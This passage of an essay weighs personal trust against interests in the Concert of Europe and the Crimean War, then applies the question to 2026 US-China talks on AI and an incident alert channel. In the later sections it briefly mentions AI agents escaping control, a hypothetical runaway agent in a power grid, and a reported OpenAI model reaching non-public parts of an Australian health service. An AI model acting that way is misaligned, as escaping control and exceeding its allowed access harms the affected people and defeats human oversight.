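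Nesselrode could advise the tsar but not overrule him. Nicholas himself raised the Turkish question with Seymour, and he gave the mission to Constantinople to Menshikov, a prince and admiral, instead of a professional diplomat. Nesselrode, a German baptised as an Anglican, was also badly placed to tell the tsar that he was exaggerating his duty to Orthodox Christians.

Nesselrode did not resign, and his tact may have made Russian policy sound milder than it was. He handed Seymour the memorandum that turned "communication" into "understanding". When Seymour objected to a passage that seemed to blame Britain for siding with France, Nesselrode explained that it expressed a hope and not a reproach. He stayed in office throughout the war, advised the next tsar, Alexander II, to accept the allies' terms in January 1856, and retired that spring.

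### The debt from Hungary

Nicholas was even surer of Austria. In 1849 he had sent an army to help the young emperor Franz Joseph crush a revolution in Hungary. When Seymour asked about Austria in February 1853, Nicholas answered, "when I speak of Russia, I speak of Austria as well." His memorandum also relied on Austria's promise to act in concert with him, presumably the one made at Münchengrätz. But Emperor Francis had died in 1835, and Metternich had been out of office since 1848.

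Franz Joseph had not forgotten the debt. Sirotkina (2018), in *The Eastern Question, the Crimean War and the End*, emphasises how hard Austria's leaders tried to save the friendship with Russia early in the war. Franz Joseph repeatedly appealed to dynastic solidarity to persuade Nicholas to leave the Ottoman Empire alone, while Nicholas thought the same solidarity obliged Austria to support him.

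In July 1853 Russian troops occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, the Ottoman principalities on the lower Danube, which was Austria's trade route to the Black Sea. Early in 1854 Nicholas sent Count Orlov to Vienna to ask Austria to promise neutrality. Franz Joseph wanted a guarantee that the Russians would not cross the Danube, but Orlov could not give one. In *A Turning Point in Austrian Policy in the Crimean War*, Schroeder (2009) examines the meetings of 22 and 25 March at which the emperor and a few ministers made the basic decisions. In June Austria demanded that Russia leave the principalities. The Russians withdrew that summer, and Austrian troops moved in. In December Austria made a treaty with Britain and France, and Malmesbury thought Austria had forfeited all claim to Russia's friendship.

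Austria never joined the fighting, but it made one side retreat and signed a treaty with the other. *Franz Joseph as ruler* and *British Foreign Policy 1815-65* both call this policy neutral, which is too mild a word. *Franz Joseph as ruler* also calls the policy the emperor's greatest mistake in foreign affairs, and it did leave Austria isolated.

The charge of ingratitude is weaker. Nicholas had his own reasons to intervene in Hungary, since a successful revolution there might have spread to Russian Poland. At Münchengrätz the two empires had also promised to preserve the Ottoman Empire and act together, yet he had occupied two of its provinces alone. Schroeder (2008), in *Austria and the Danubian Principalities, 1853–1856*, describes a widespread view that Austria wanted the principalities for itself. Whether it was seeking territory or security, Austria cared more about the Danube than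 about returning the tsar's favor.

### Whether war would have come anyway

The war can be explained without these personal understandings, since Nicholas would have faced the same opponents even if he had judged Aberdeen correctly. Britain wanted to keep Russia away from the Straits and the routes to India, and a right to protect millions of the sultan's subjects would have given the tsar a permanent excuse to interfere. Napoleon III stood to gain from a quarrel that split the conservative empires. The Ottoman ministers, who took no part in the private talks, refused Menshikov's demands in May, insisted on changing a compromise that Russia had accepted in August, and declared war in October.

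Nicholas's conduct that summer supports this view. In June the British and French fleets moved to the entrance of the Dardanelles, which should have ended any certainty that Britain would stand aside. He still sent his army into the principalities in July. His faith in Aberdeen can hardly explain that decision, although he was still counting on Austria.

Yet these interests had been in conflict for twenty years without a war between the great powers. In 1840 and 1841 even Palmerston had worked with Russia over Egypt and the Straits, through signed conventions that included other powers. Conflicting interests made another crisis likely. The personal understandings probably mattered most at its start, in the winter of 1852 to 1853, when Nicholas was deciding how much to demand and could still have asked for less without the public humiliation this would have brought by the summer, after the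 sultan had rejected his ultimatum.

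## How much personal trust explains, compared with interests, fear of revolution and rules

The peace among the great powers survived the death or departure of most of the statesmen who made it. Scholars therefore explain it mostly by things that outlast a minister, such as borders, alliances, rules and the fear of revolution. They have not settled the matter. LaRoche (2023), in his *Review* of a book by Glenda Sluga, counts the peace among the "battlegrounds" of international relations.

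### Statesmen and the rules they accepted

Henry Kissinger gives individual statesmen the most credit. In *A World Restored* (1957), he argued that a lasting peace needs legitimacy, meaning that every great power accepts the international order well enough not to try to overthrow it, whether or not the order is just. He thought Metternich and Castlereagh created such an order by giving France a peace it could live with. He later added that a balance of power limits a state's ability to overturn the order, while shared values limit its desire to. In *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, Rendall (2006) thinks this is almost right. He points out that the powers agreed less and less on values over time, but four of the five stayed content with what they had.

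Kissinger presents Castlereagh as nearly alone in Britain in understanding what he had helped to build. If so, Britain's commitment should have weakened when he died, and it did. But Castlereagh's own last instructions had already kept Britain at a distance from most of the congress's business. Legitimacy is a problematic explanation because a power that did well in 1815 would have accepted the order anyway. The historian Adam Zamoyski, whose work Kwan reviews, denies that the settlement ever had real legitimacy.

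In *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), Paul Schroeder argued that a whole generation of statesmen had learned from repeated defeat and replaced the old competition for territory with rules of mutual restraint. His main evidence is that Britain and Russia mostly left the rest of Europe alone after 1815, although no coalition of the other states could have stopped the two from imposing their will together. If he was right, losing one minister should have changed little. Schroeder did not even think Metternich fitted the description of a Concert statesman.

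In *Territory and Commitment*, Slantchev (2005) reasonably objects that Schroeder describes a change in behaviour and then treats the description as an explanation. Schroeder says that British and Russian dominance was predatory before 1815 and fairly benign afterwards, but not why the two governments' aims changed. Defeat is a possible cause, but Austria, Prussia and Russia had been defeated many times before 1812 without learning to cooperate.

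### Incentives after a great war

In his 1985 article *From Balance to Concert*, Jervis reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone's principles changed. He finds only three concerts in modern history, in 1815–1854, 1919–1920 and 1945–1946, and each followed a war against a state that had tried to dominate the rest. Such a war binds the victors together, because they still fear the loser, and makes them much less willing to fight again.

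The worked example shows how far this could reduce the need for trust. In the assurance problem, a minister should choose restraint only if he thinks the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose that allies now come to the aid of any state that a partner exploits, so that being caught unarmed is worth 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, while arming is still worth 2 + *p*, so the threshold falls to one half. Suppose also that the last war was so terrible that mutual arming is worth 1 instead of 2. Arming is then worth 1 + 2*p*, so the minister needs almost no trust, because restraint is the better choice if there is any chance that the other side will choose it too.

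Jervis allows that personal ties play some part. He writes that leaders may become close enough to want one another to stay in power, and that cooperation helps them stay there, but he gives this one sentence and no example. He says more about how confidence in a partner can go wrong. In the late 1840s the French prime minister acted against British wishes in Spain because he assumed that Britain's leaders would not accept a permanent break, and good relations between the two countries did not survive the dispute. Nicholas made a similar mistake about Aberdeen in 1853.

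A new minister inherits the same incentives, so on this account his predecessor's friendships should not matter much. Cooperation should decay slowly, as people who remember the war retire. The account's main weakness is that it rests on one real case, because two of the three concerts lasted about a year. Slantchev also notes that other great wars, including those that ended in 1648 and 1763, produced no lasting reluctance to fight. Humphreys sees a practical problem, since nobody can create a concert to prevent a great war if concerts form only after one.

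Slantchev also relies on incentives, but not on weariness. He argues that the map drawn in 1815 gave several powers a stake in every important border, so any state that tried to move one would face a coalition with the motive and strength to stop it. Britain and Russia had got what they wanted, and the threat of a coalition deterred France and Prussia. He calls the arrangement self-enforcing because each state upheld it out of self-interest, without the need for a court or police.

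Slantchev cites Kalevi Holsti's count, in which the great powers fought one another 20 times between 1715 and 1814, and only once during the Concert. Territory was at issue in 23 of the 34 European conflicts in the earlier period and 5 of the 13 in the later one. Unlike most writers on the Concert, Slantchev also says what would count against his argument, such as a British or Russian attempt to change the borders of 1815, or a French attempt that nobody opposed.

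If he is right, the departure of a minister should make no difference. His explanation is weakest in the Near East. He accepts that the settlement did not cover the Ottoman Empire, so the settlement's borders cannot explain why Austria, Britain and Russia avoided war over Turkey for so long. He also assumes that rulers wanted the same things as their eighteenth-century predecessors. Rendall disagrees, citing Frederick William III of Prussia, who, unlike Frederick II, had learned to hate war as a boy and hated it more as an adult.

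### Public promises and the fear of revolution

According to Osiander's 2015 review, Jennifer Mitzen's *Power in Concert* (2013) argues that when governments make a promise jointly and in public, each is under pressure to keep it even when its original reasons have gone. The states have to expect to meet again, but they need not like one another or hold similar beliefs. They start "to talk as if obligated" and then feel less free to act differently. Buzan and Lawson (2016), in another review of the book, call what the meetings produced a "thin social bond".

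Metternich and Castlereagh applied this sort of pressure in 1821, when they reminded Tsar Alexander of his promises never to act apart from the Alliance. Mitzen's main evidence comes from comparing the 1820s, when the powers publicly committed themselves to keeping Europe stable, with the early 1850s, when they made no such commitment in a very similar Russo-Turkish crisis.

A public commitment should also bind a minister's successor. This helps to explain why the understanding of 1844 was worth so little, since it rested only on a private conversation between Nicholas and three ministers. But Osiander complains that Mitzen does not clearly explain why the powers failed to commit themselves the second time. He suspects that they had become less worried about the stability of Europe, and that fear of revolution mattered more all along than she allows. If so, fear caused both the cooperation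 and the public promise.

Mark Haas gives ideology the leading role in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989*, which includes the Concert from 1815 to 1848 among its five periods. He argues that leaders judge how dangerous another state is partly by how far its political beliefs differ from their own. A government with a very different ideology seems to threaten leaders' hold on power at home as well as their country's security. The split at Troppau fits his argument well, because three absolute monarchies signed the protocol and two constitutional ones did not.

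Fear of revolution could lead monarchs to support one another without affection or trust. Jervis quotes a letter of 1854 in which the king of Prussia promised to draw his sword if revolution attacked Austria. In the same sentence he called Austria "intriguing" and said he would be acting out of "self-preservation".

By Haas's reasoning, a change of minister should matter only if the new minister has different politics. The change from Castlereagh to Canning fits this, since both were Tories and the substance of British policy changed only moderately. Other cases fit less well. Britain and Russia were about as far apart in ideology as any two great powers, but they cooperated over Greece in 1826 and over Egypt in 1840. Austria and Russia were close in ideology but fell out in 1854, though that is after Haas's period ends. There is also some doubt about how sincere the fear of revolution was.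 According to Kwan, Zamoyski thinks that it was often genuine but that governments also found it a convenient excuse for more surveillance and control.

### Kagan, Rendall and Russia's chances in Turkey

Korina Kagan doubts that the Concert achieved much that needs explaining. In *The Myth of the European Concert* she examined the Eastern Question between 1821 and 1841 and found that the powers pursued their own interests as usual. Lindley, in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, quotes her conclusion that these findings "deprive institutionalism of its strongest case in the security area". Institutionalism is the view that international institutions change what states do. If Kagan is right, it should have made little difference who was foreign minister, since anyone in the job would have followed the national interest.

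The best answer to her is Matthew Rendall's research on what Russia could have taken from the Ottoman Empire but did not. In 1821 neither Austria nor Britain could have stopped a Russian attack. Rendall grants that Alexander may have feared a coalition, but thinks the tsar's opposition to revolution and commitment to the Concert mattered at least as much. In 1822 Alexander told Capodistrias that he preferred the Austrian line solely because peace in Europe depended on unity among the governments. Capodistrias opposed that line, and Alexander may have wanted a dignified reason for it, but he did not claim to be relying on Metternich's good faith.

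The evidence from 1829 is stronger. A Russian army was approaching Constantinople at the end of a victorious war, and Britain and France avoided a confrontation. Nesselrode told the Russian commander that the British and French envoys could do "very little harm". Nicholas stopped anyway and took only modest gains in Asia. His advisory committee had received a memorandum arguing that Russia needed secure borders and influence, not more land. Nesselrode also warned that destroying the Ottoman Empire would eventually unite Europe against Russia.

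Rendall attributes Russia's restraint partly to self-interest. The Russians thought they could dominate a weakened Turkey, and they expected the other powers to demand a share if it collapsed. In his view, the balance of power held Russia back in some crises, and in others its rulers held back because they were cautious by temperament and satisfied with their frontiers. His evidence seriously weakens the claim that states simply take what they can. It gives much less support to the idea that personal trust mattered, because a cautious tsar could leave Constantinople alone without trusting the British.

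The table compares the explanations. Most of these writers do not discuss the loss of a minister directly, so the fourth column gives what their arguments imply.

| | Mechanism | Main evidence | If a trusted minister leaves | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kissinger** | Skilled statesmen build an order that all accept | The lenient peace with France | Commitment weakens if his country never shared his aims | Powers may accept an order only because they did well from it |
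| **Schroeder** | A generation learns restraint from defeat | British and Russian restraint | Little changes | The cause of the change is unclear |
| **Jervis** | A great war changes what states gain and lose | Three concerts, all after such wars | Little changes, but cooperation decays with memory | Only one concert lasted |
| **Slantchev** | Any challenger to the borders meets a coalition | Far fewer wars over territory | Nothing changes | The Ottoman Empire lay outside the settlement |
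| **Mitzen** | Joint public promises create pressure to keep them | The 1820s compared with 1853 | The promise binds his successor | Why the powers made no such promise in 1853 |
| **Haas** | Rulers with similar beliefs fear one another less | The split between East and West | Policy changes only if his successor's beliefs differ | Britain and Russia cooperated in 1826 and 1840 |
| **Kagan** | Each state follows its own interest | Power politics over Turkey, 1821–1841 | Nothing changes | Russia's restraint in 1829 |
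| **Rendall** | Deterrence, and cautious rulers | Russian internal papers | Little changes, unless a reckless ruler takes over | Restraint may have cost Russia little |

### Causing cooperation and easing it

None of these scholars makes trust between ministers the main cause of the peace. A more modest claim is that trust eased cooperation the powers already had other reasons to want. On this view, they would have agreed even without it, though later or on different terms. Trust would count as a cause of their cooperation if they would otherwise have quarrelled or acted alone.

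Lindley has the best evidence that personal contact made diplomacy easier, though he studied meetings and not friendship. Five states that talk only in pairs need ten meetings to all hear from one another, while a conference needs one. Metternich, looking forward to seeing Castlereagh, expected to achieve more in a few days than "in six months of writing". Lindley compared five crises between 1814 and the 1830s with the first partition of Poland in 1772, when there were no such conferences. He found that in four of the five, meeting together modestly improved what the powers knew about one another. Two of those crises ended in peaceful settlements and two in peaceful standoffs.

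In Lindley's account, the improved information mostly helped the powers to threaten one another efficiently, by showing quickly who would fight and over what. It did not make them more friendly. One of his examples doesn't work. He says that Austria, Britain and France forced Prussia and Russia to back down by revealing their secret alliance of January 1815 the day after they made it. But Castlereagh was still avoiding the tsar's question about it four days after the signing, and Rendall finds that Alexander was looking for a compromise before the treaty existed. Castlereagh's private warning to Humboldt would have been a better example.

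A minister can also stay close to an ally because he does not trust him. Schroeder showed that states use alliances to control their partners, and historians describe Metternich and Castlereagh as "grouping" Alexander, or drawing him into common action so that he could not act alone. *The Conduct of Conduct*, a paper on the Concert, likewise treats managing one another's behaviour as an important part of what the great powers did. Frequent meetings and friendly letters are therefore poor evidence of trust on their own.

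When there is little time, personal contact that would otherwise only make a settlement easier can determine whether there is one. Jervis gives the example of July 1914, when German secrecy kept the other powers from making timely threats that might have prevented the war. Something similar could have happened a century earlier. Rendall thinks Russia had an opportunity for war in late 1814, before Britain had made peace with the United States or allied itself with Austria and France. Nesselrode had written in September that, with Prussia and half a million men on Russia's side, Austria could only protest. Castlereagh and the other ministers took about a month to arrange the final exchange of territory in person. By courier, it might have taken much of the year, while armies waited in Poland and Saxony. Saving time is the most plausible way personal contact could have made the difference between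 peace and war at Vienna, but this remains a guess, since the tsar does not seem to have wanted to fight.

### When the people changed

A simple way to test whether personal trust contributed to cooperation is to look for cases in which relationships changed while interests stayed roughly the same. If trust mattered, cooperation should have changed with it.

Castlereagh's death is the clearest test of how much personal trust mattered, since Austria and Britain kept working together over Turkey without him. But the conference at Vienna met only a month later, and Wellington was carrying Castlereagh's instructions, so the conference cannot show how long Castlereagh's influence would otherwise have lasted.

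The Belgian crisis of 1830 is a harder test, because it threatened a general war and most of the Vienna statesmen had gone. A revolution had put a new king on the French throne. Nicholas wanted to crush the Belgian revolt, chiefly to uphold a lawful monarch, though he also had personal ties to the Netherlands. Rendall finds that he held back because France threatened to resist, Prussia refused to be dragged into a war, and he needed British support. So the powers kept the peace without most of the old friendships, and the one personal tie that stands out favoured intervention.

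Relations between Britain and Russia give even less support to trust as an explanation. Palmerston had suspected Nicholas of planning to partition the Ottoman Empire, yet the two governments cooperated over Egypt and the Straits in 1840 and 1841. Aberdeen trusted Nicholas, but Britain and Russia went to war during Aberdeen's ministry. In both periods each government said it wanted to preserve the Ottoman Empire, but their interests had changed somewhat, since the danger to the empire came from Mehmet Ali in 1840 and from the tsar in 1853.

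Individuals could still make a great difference without trusting anyone. In 1840 all the great powers except France ordered Mehmet Ali, whom France supported, to leave northern Syria. The French prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, began to rearm, hoping to bargain from strength, though he knew an accident might start a war. King Louis-Philippe would not take that risk and forced Thiers out of office. France's military position was the same under either man's policy. According to Rendall, the king hated war and feared it would bring revolution. Those were reasons for caution whatever he thought of Palmerston.

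Alexander refused to fight Turkey in 1821, but his brother Nicholas, who succeeded him in 1825, went to war in 1828. Some of this difference came from changed circumstances rather than the change of tsar. Russia had begun to turn away from Austria and towards Britain before Alexander died, and Egypt had intervened in Greece.

### When the interests changed

The test also works in reverse, on pairs of men who stayed in office while their states' interests changed. Metternich and Castlereagh disagreed publicly over Naples in January 1821 and worked closely together over Turkey that October. Their opinions of each other's character are unlikely to have changed much in nine months. Metternich and Nesselrode were on opposite sides in 1826, then signed the convention of Münchengrätz in 1833. Franz Joseph accepted a Russian army from Nicholas I in 1849 and forced another out of the Danubian principalities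 in 1854. In all three cases, the states' interests predict what happened better than the personal relationship does.

Frederick William's decision in 1814 is the main exception. His chancellor was prepared to join Austria and Britain in resisting Russia over Poland if Prussia got Saxony, but the king gave way when the tsar insisted. Fear may have played a part, since Rendall notes that Prussian officials doubted whether Austria and Prussia could take on Russia together. The king's attachment to Alexander probably mattered too, but it helped end the cooperation between Austria and Prussia. There is no equally good case in which affection or trust made two powers cooperate against their apparent interests.

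This comparison slightly favours interests as an explanation, because historians usually identify a state's interests after they know what it did. Austria had an interest in the Danube in 1854, but it also had an interest in keeping its only reliable ally against revolution. If Franz Joseph had sided with Nicholas, a historian could have explained that by interests too. The cases of Naples and Turkey are less affected by this problem, since Metternich and Castlereagh both wrote down what they wanted before they knew the outcome.

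The effects of personal ties on the speed and terms of agreements are easier to find. Castlereagh and Metternich agreed on a common argument at Hanover in a few days, and Castlereagh's knowledge of the other ministers helped him to trade Thorn for Leipzig. In both cases the governments already had reason to settle. The ministers knew from acquaintance whom to approach and what he was likely to accept. That knowledge was valuable, but it required only a good understanding of the other man, not trust in him.

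### Agreement among scholars and the limits of the evidence

Scholars agree more than their arguments suggest. Lascurettes finds a general consensus that the makers of the Concert saw their work as a break with the old balance-of-power diplomacy. Jervis, Slantchev and Rendall all think most of the powers were satisfied with their territory after 1815, and that this made restraint easier. Even explanations that stress rules and public promises do not depend on the ministers having been friends.

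Historians disagree most about whether the statesmen had changed or only their circumstances had, and the evidence may never settle this. Nicholas I may have shown restraint towards the Ottoman Empire in 1829 because he had accepted new rules, or because he had calculated that a weak neighbour was better than a strong one. The Russian papers contain both kinds of reasoning, sometimes from the same official.

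Trust is also hard to distinguish from shared interest. If Hardin is right that people trust those who have a reason to look after their interests, the two will usually appear and disappear together, and a few pairs of ministers over forty years are not enough to separate them. Quarrels are also overrepresented in the record. Rendall admits that by studying crises he leaves out disputes that never arose, and a word between two ministers who trusted each other might have settled some of these before anyone wrote a dispatch. Strong evidence would be a document in which a minister gives up something he could safely have taken because he believes a particular colleague's promise. In the Russian papers that Rendall quotes, the officials write about frontiers, money and hostile coalitions, and none of them gives trust in a colleague's promise as a reason.

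## Personal channels on AI between heads of government and their officials

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they discussed artificial intelligence each time. They talk through interpreters, and their upbringings have about as little in common as Reagan's and Gorbachev's did. Trump's father built apartment blocks in New York, while Xi's father was a Communist guerrilla leader who became a vice-premier.

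Both governments nevertheless present the two presidents' acquaintance as what holds relations together. In July the Chinese foreign ministry called diplomacy between heads of state irreplaceable, according to The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents' relationship now defined relations between their countries (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)).

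### Beijing in May

A month before the Beijing meeting, the American company Anthropic had released a model called Mythos to only a few organisations because it was so good at hacking. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the specialist Lizzi Lee says that Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for keeping the model from China. They then began to worry that American firms could build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing an incentive to agree on rules against misuse and on crisis communication. This shared interest would have been just as strong between two leaders who had never met.

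The governments described the outcome differently. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opened with business confidence and a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later a Chinese spokesman announced that the presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that Washington had issued no similar statement at the time of writing and that, according to the US trade representative, nobody had discussed export controls on chips.

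Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" because Washington could advertise deals and Beijing could advertise a doctrine. Ambiguity also made the 1844 understanding between Nicholas I and the British ministers useful to both sides, until the tsar relied on it.

### Washington in September

The two governments held AI talks only once under Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The new talks were the first under Trump, and Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side. On 20 September he and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end of a report on trade. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent told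 the American broadcaster CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line, and hoped to start work on protocols for the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control and hackers who work for no government.

The presidents met four days later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists what the White House then announced:

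- The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November.
- They would set up a channel for SI incidents, the AI incident channel.
- They would call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It found no major breakthroughs but quotes analysts who valued the new working groups.

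The presidents agreed to no limits. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Earlier that month Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). If both governments believe this about losing the race, they face something like the prisoner's dilemma in the worked example, where restraint is not worthwhile even when each man is certain the other is honest.

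A government gives up much less by warning a rival about an accident, and both sides gain if the warning prevents mistaken retaliation. The presidents therefore settled the part of the problem that needed the least trust. The ministers at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818 also agreed most easily when they had little to lose.

### The American and Chinese versions

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI, which he considered one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in three ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major military operation without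 a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, while the last might require only that a general approve the campaign.

In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and keep it "under human control". The account contains nothing about military decisions. Bessent may still be right, because leaders often say more in private than their governments publish. But China could easily deny a promise that only the Americans have recorded. In 1844 Nesselrode wrote up the tsar's conversations with British ministers as an "eventual engagement", which no British cabinet ever adopted.

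Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer statement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The table compares the public statements from September to November. It draws partly on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) and Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the Chinese report of the September talks.

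| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| **Incidents** | Swift notice of a serious incident | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| **Tests before release** | Bessent expected to exchange methods | Not listed |
| **Human control** | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |
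| **Rivalry** | US labs must keep their lead | Each should use its strengths, not guard against the other |

The two governments clearly agree that they should talk and warn each other. Most measures that would require either of them to change its behaviour appear on only one side.

### The AI incident channel

By early December, there was no public evidence that the AI incident channel was working. In mid-November, EconoTimes found that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. The original American proposal concerned incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026)), but that describes the channel's purpose more than a threshold for using it. Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue's November session took place.

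According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The United States and China also have a poor record with their existing emergency lines. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister and Beijing refused.

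Even if someone answers, they may not believe the message. Suppose that Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside their power grid, and their government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it got there by accident. Washington calls to say that it was an accident, as it always would after a real one. If Washington would also say so after every deliberate attack, the estimate should stay at 60 per cent. If Washington would say so after only half of its deliberate attacks, the estimate should rise to 75 per cent.

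A warning that comes before the Chinese have noticed anything is much more convincing, since few attackers would give their victim time to react. If Washington would send an early warning with only one attack in ten, the estimate should rise to about 94 per cent. A fast alert can therefore partly substitute for trust.

However, how quickly leaders can warn each other about an AI incident depends on how soon the company involved tells them. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

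Both governments also break into each other's networks on purpose. After the Beijing meeting, Trump said he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, who responded by raising American ones. "What they do, we do too," Trump told reporters, which CSIS describes as a significant concession. An American official who reported a runaway agent in a Chinese network might have to explain why the agent had been operating near that network.

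In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the channel a good first step but points out that alerts help only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### Friendship and chips in Shenzhen

Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two men hugged at the foot of the aircraft stairs. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling "my friend" Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

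A new American rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day they met, three days after the Commerce Department announced it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad instead of importing them. Five days after the meeting, Caixin reported that the United States had blacklisted several companies in South-East Asia, including one linked to the Chinese firm Alibaba.

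Trump could have delayed the rule but did not, so his friendship with Xi did not lead him to show restraint over the most valuable resource in the AI race. A week before the meeting, an editorial in China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China.

The meeting went well despite the rule, and the two governments had also extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. The leaders' friendship may have helped, since two leaders on worse terms might have cancelled the meeting. But mutual vulnerability can explain the calm on its own. Each country can badly hurt the other's economy, China through rare earths and the United States through chips, and both tried to in 2025. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks such pressure has become a dead end that does damage without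 giving either side stable leverage.

Trump agreed in December 2025 to let the American company Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. By May none had reportedly arrived, because Beijing had restricted purchases, and in November Bessent still noted "a paucity of orders". He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own chips. Lee describes a division in Beijing between officials who want the computing power and security officials who fear depending on American technology.

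China has been unwilling to let Trump, or whoever follows him, decide whether its data centres get chips. In September Xi spoke of building peace by accumulating mutual trust, but he and Trump have so far shown each other little trust on chips.

### Bessent, He Lifeng and the trade negotiators

The officials who handle AI between the two governments are mostly trade negotiators. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai say they were chosen because the trade teams, after many rounds of talks, had a relatively frequent and stable channel. Bessent and He Lifeng had negotiated in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur in 2025. Like the allied ambassadors in Paris after 1815, they have had to produce answers together whether or not they liked each other.

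Personal friction evidently did not matter much once both governments wanted a deal. In October 2025 Bessent publicly called Li Chenggang, He Lifeng's deputy in the talks, "slightly unhinged". Less than two weeks later, Li took part in the talks in Kuala Lumpur where the two sides agreed on the outline of a truce.

Access has not given either man control over the other's government. In a video call on 6 November, Vice Premier He expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026)). Ten days later the Commerce Department, which Bessent does not run, announced more. Bessent had voiced differences with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chips, but after Shenzhen he told CNBC that all of Trump's officials were committed to following the president's instructions.

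Trade negotiators who handle AI also have to deal with soybeans, coal and tariffs in the same weeks, and they may be tempted to trade a safety measure for a concession on something else. The Fudan scholars therefore expected the AI dialogue to lean towards trade. Summits add pressure to produce something visible. In October, sources told reporters that both sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible "deliverable" for Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The researchers at CSIS think technology disputes are poorly suited to symbolic meetings of leaders, and that Washington first needs to settle its own policy.

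### Testing bodies and unofficial talks

Engineers could take over part of the work. Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for evaluating advanced models before release. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this kind of evaluation. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes formed in 2025.

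Exchanging test methods requires little personal trust, since each side can check for itself whether a test works. But a good test of whether a model can attack a power station is also partly a guide to attacking one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could hold up even this. The American centre is not neutral either. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

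Unofficial talks began before the government dialogue. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing started meetings on AI and national security in 2019. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together Western and Chinese scientists. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

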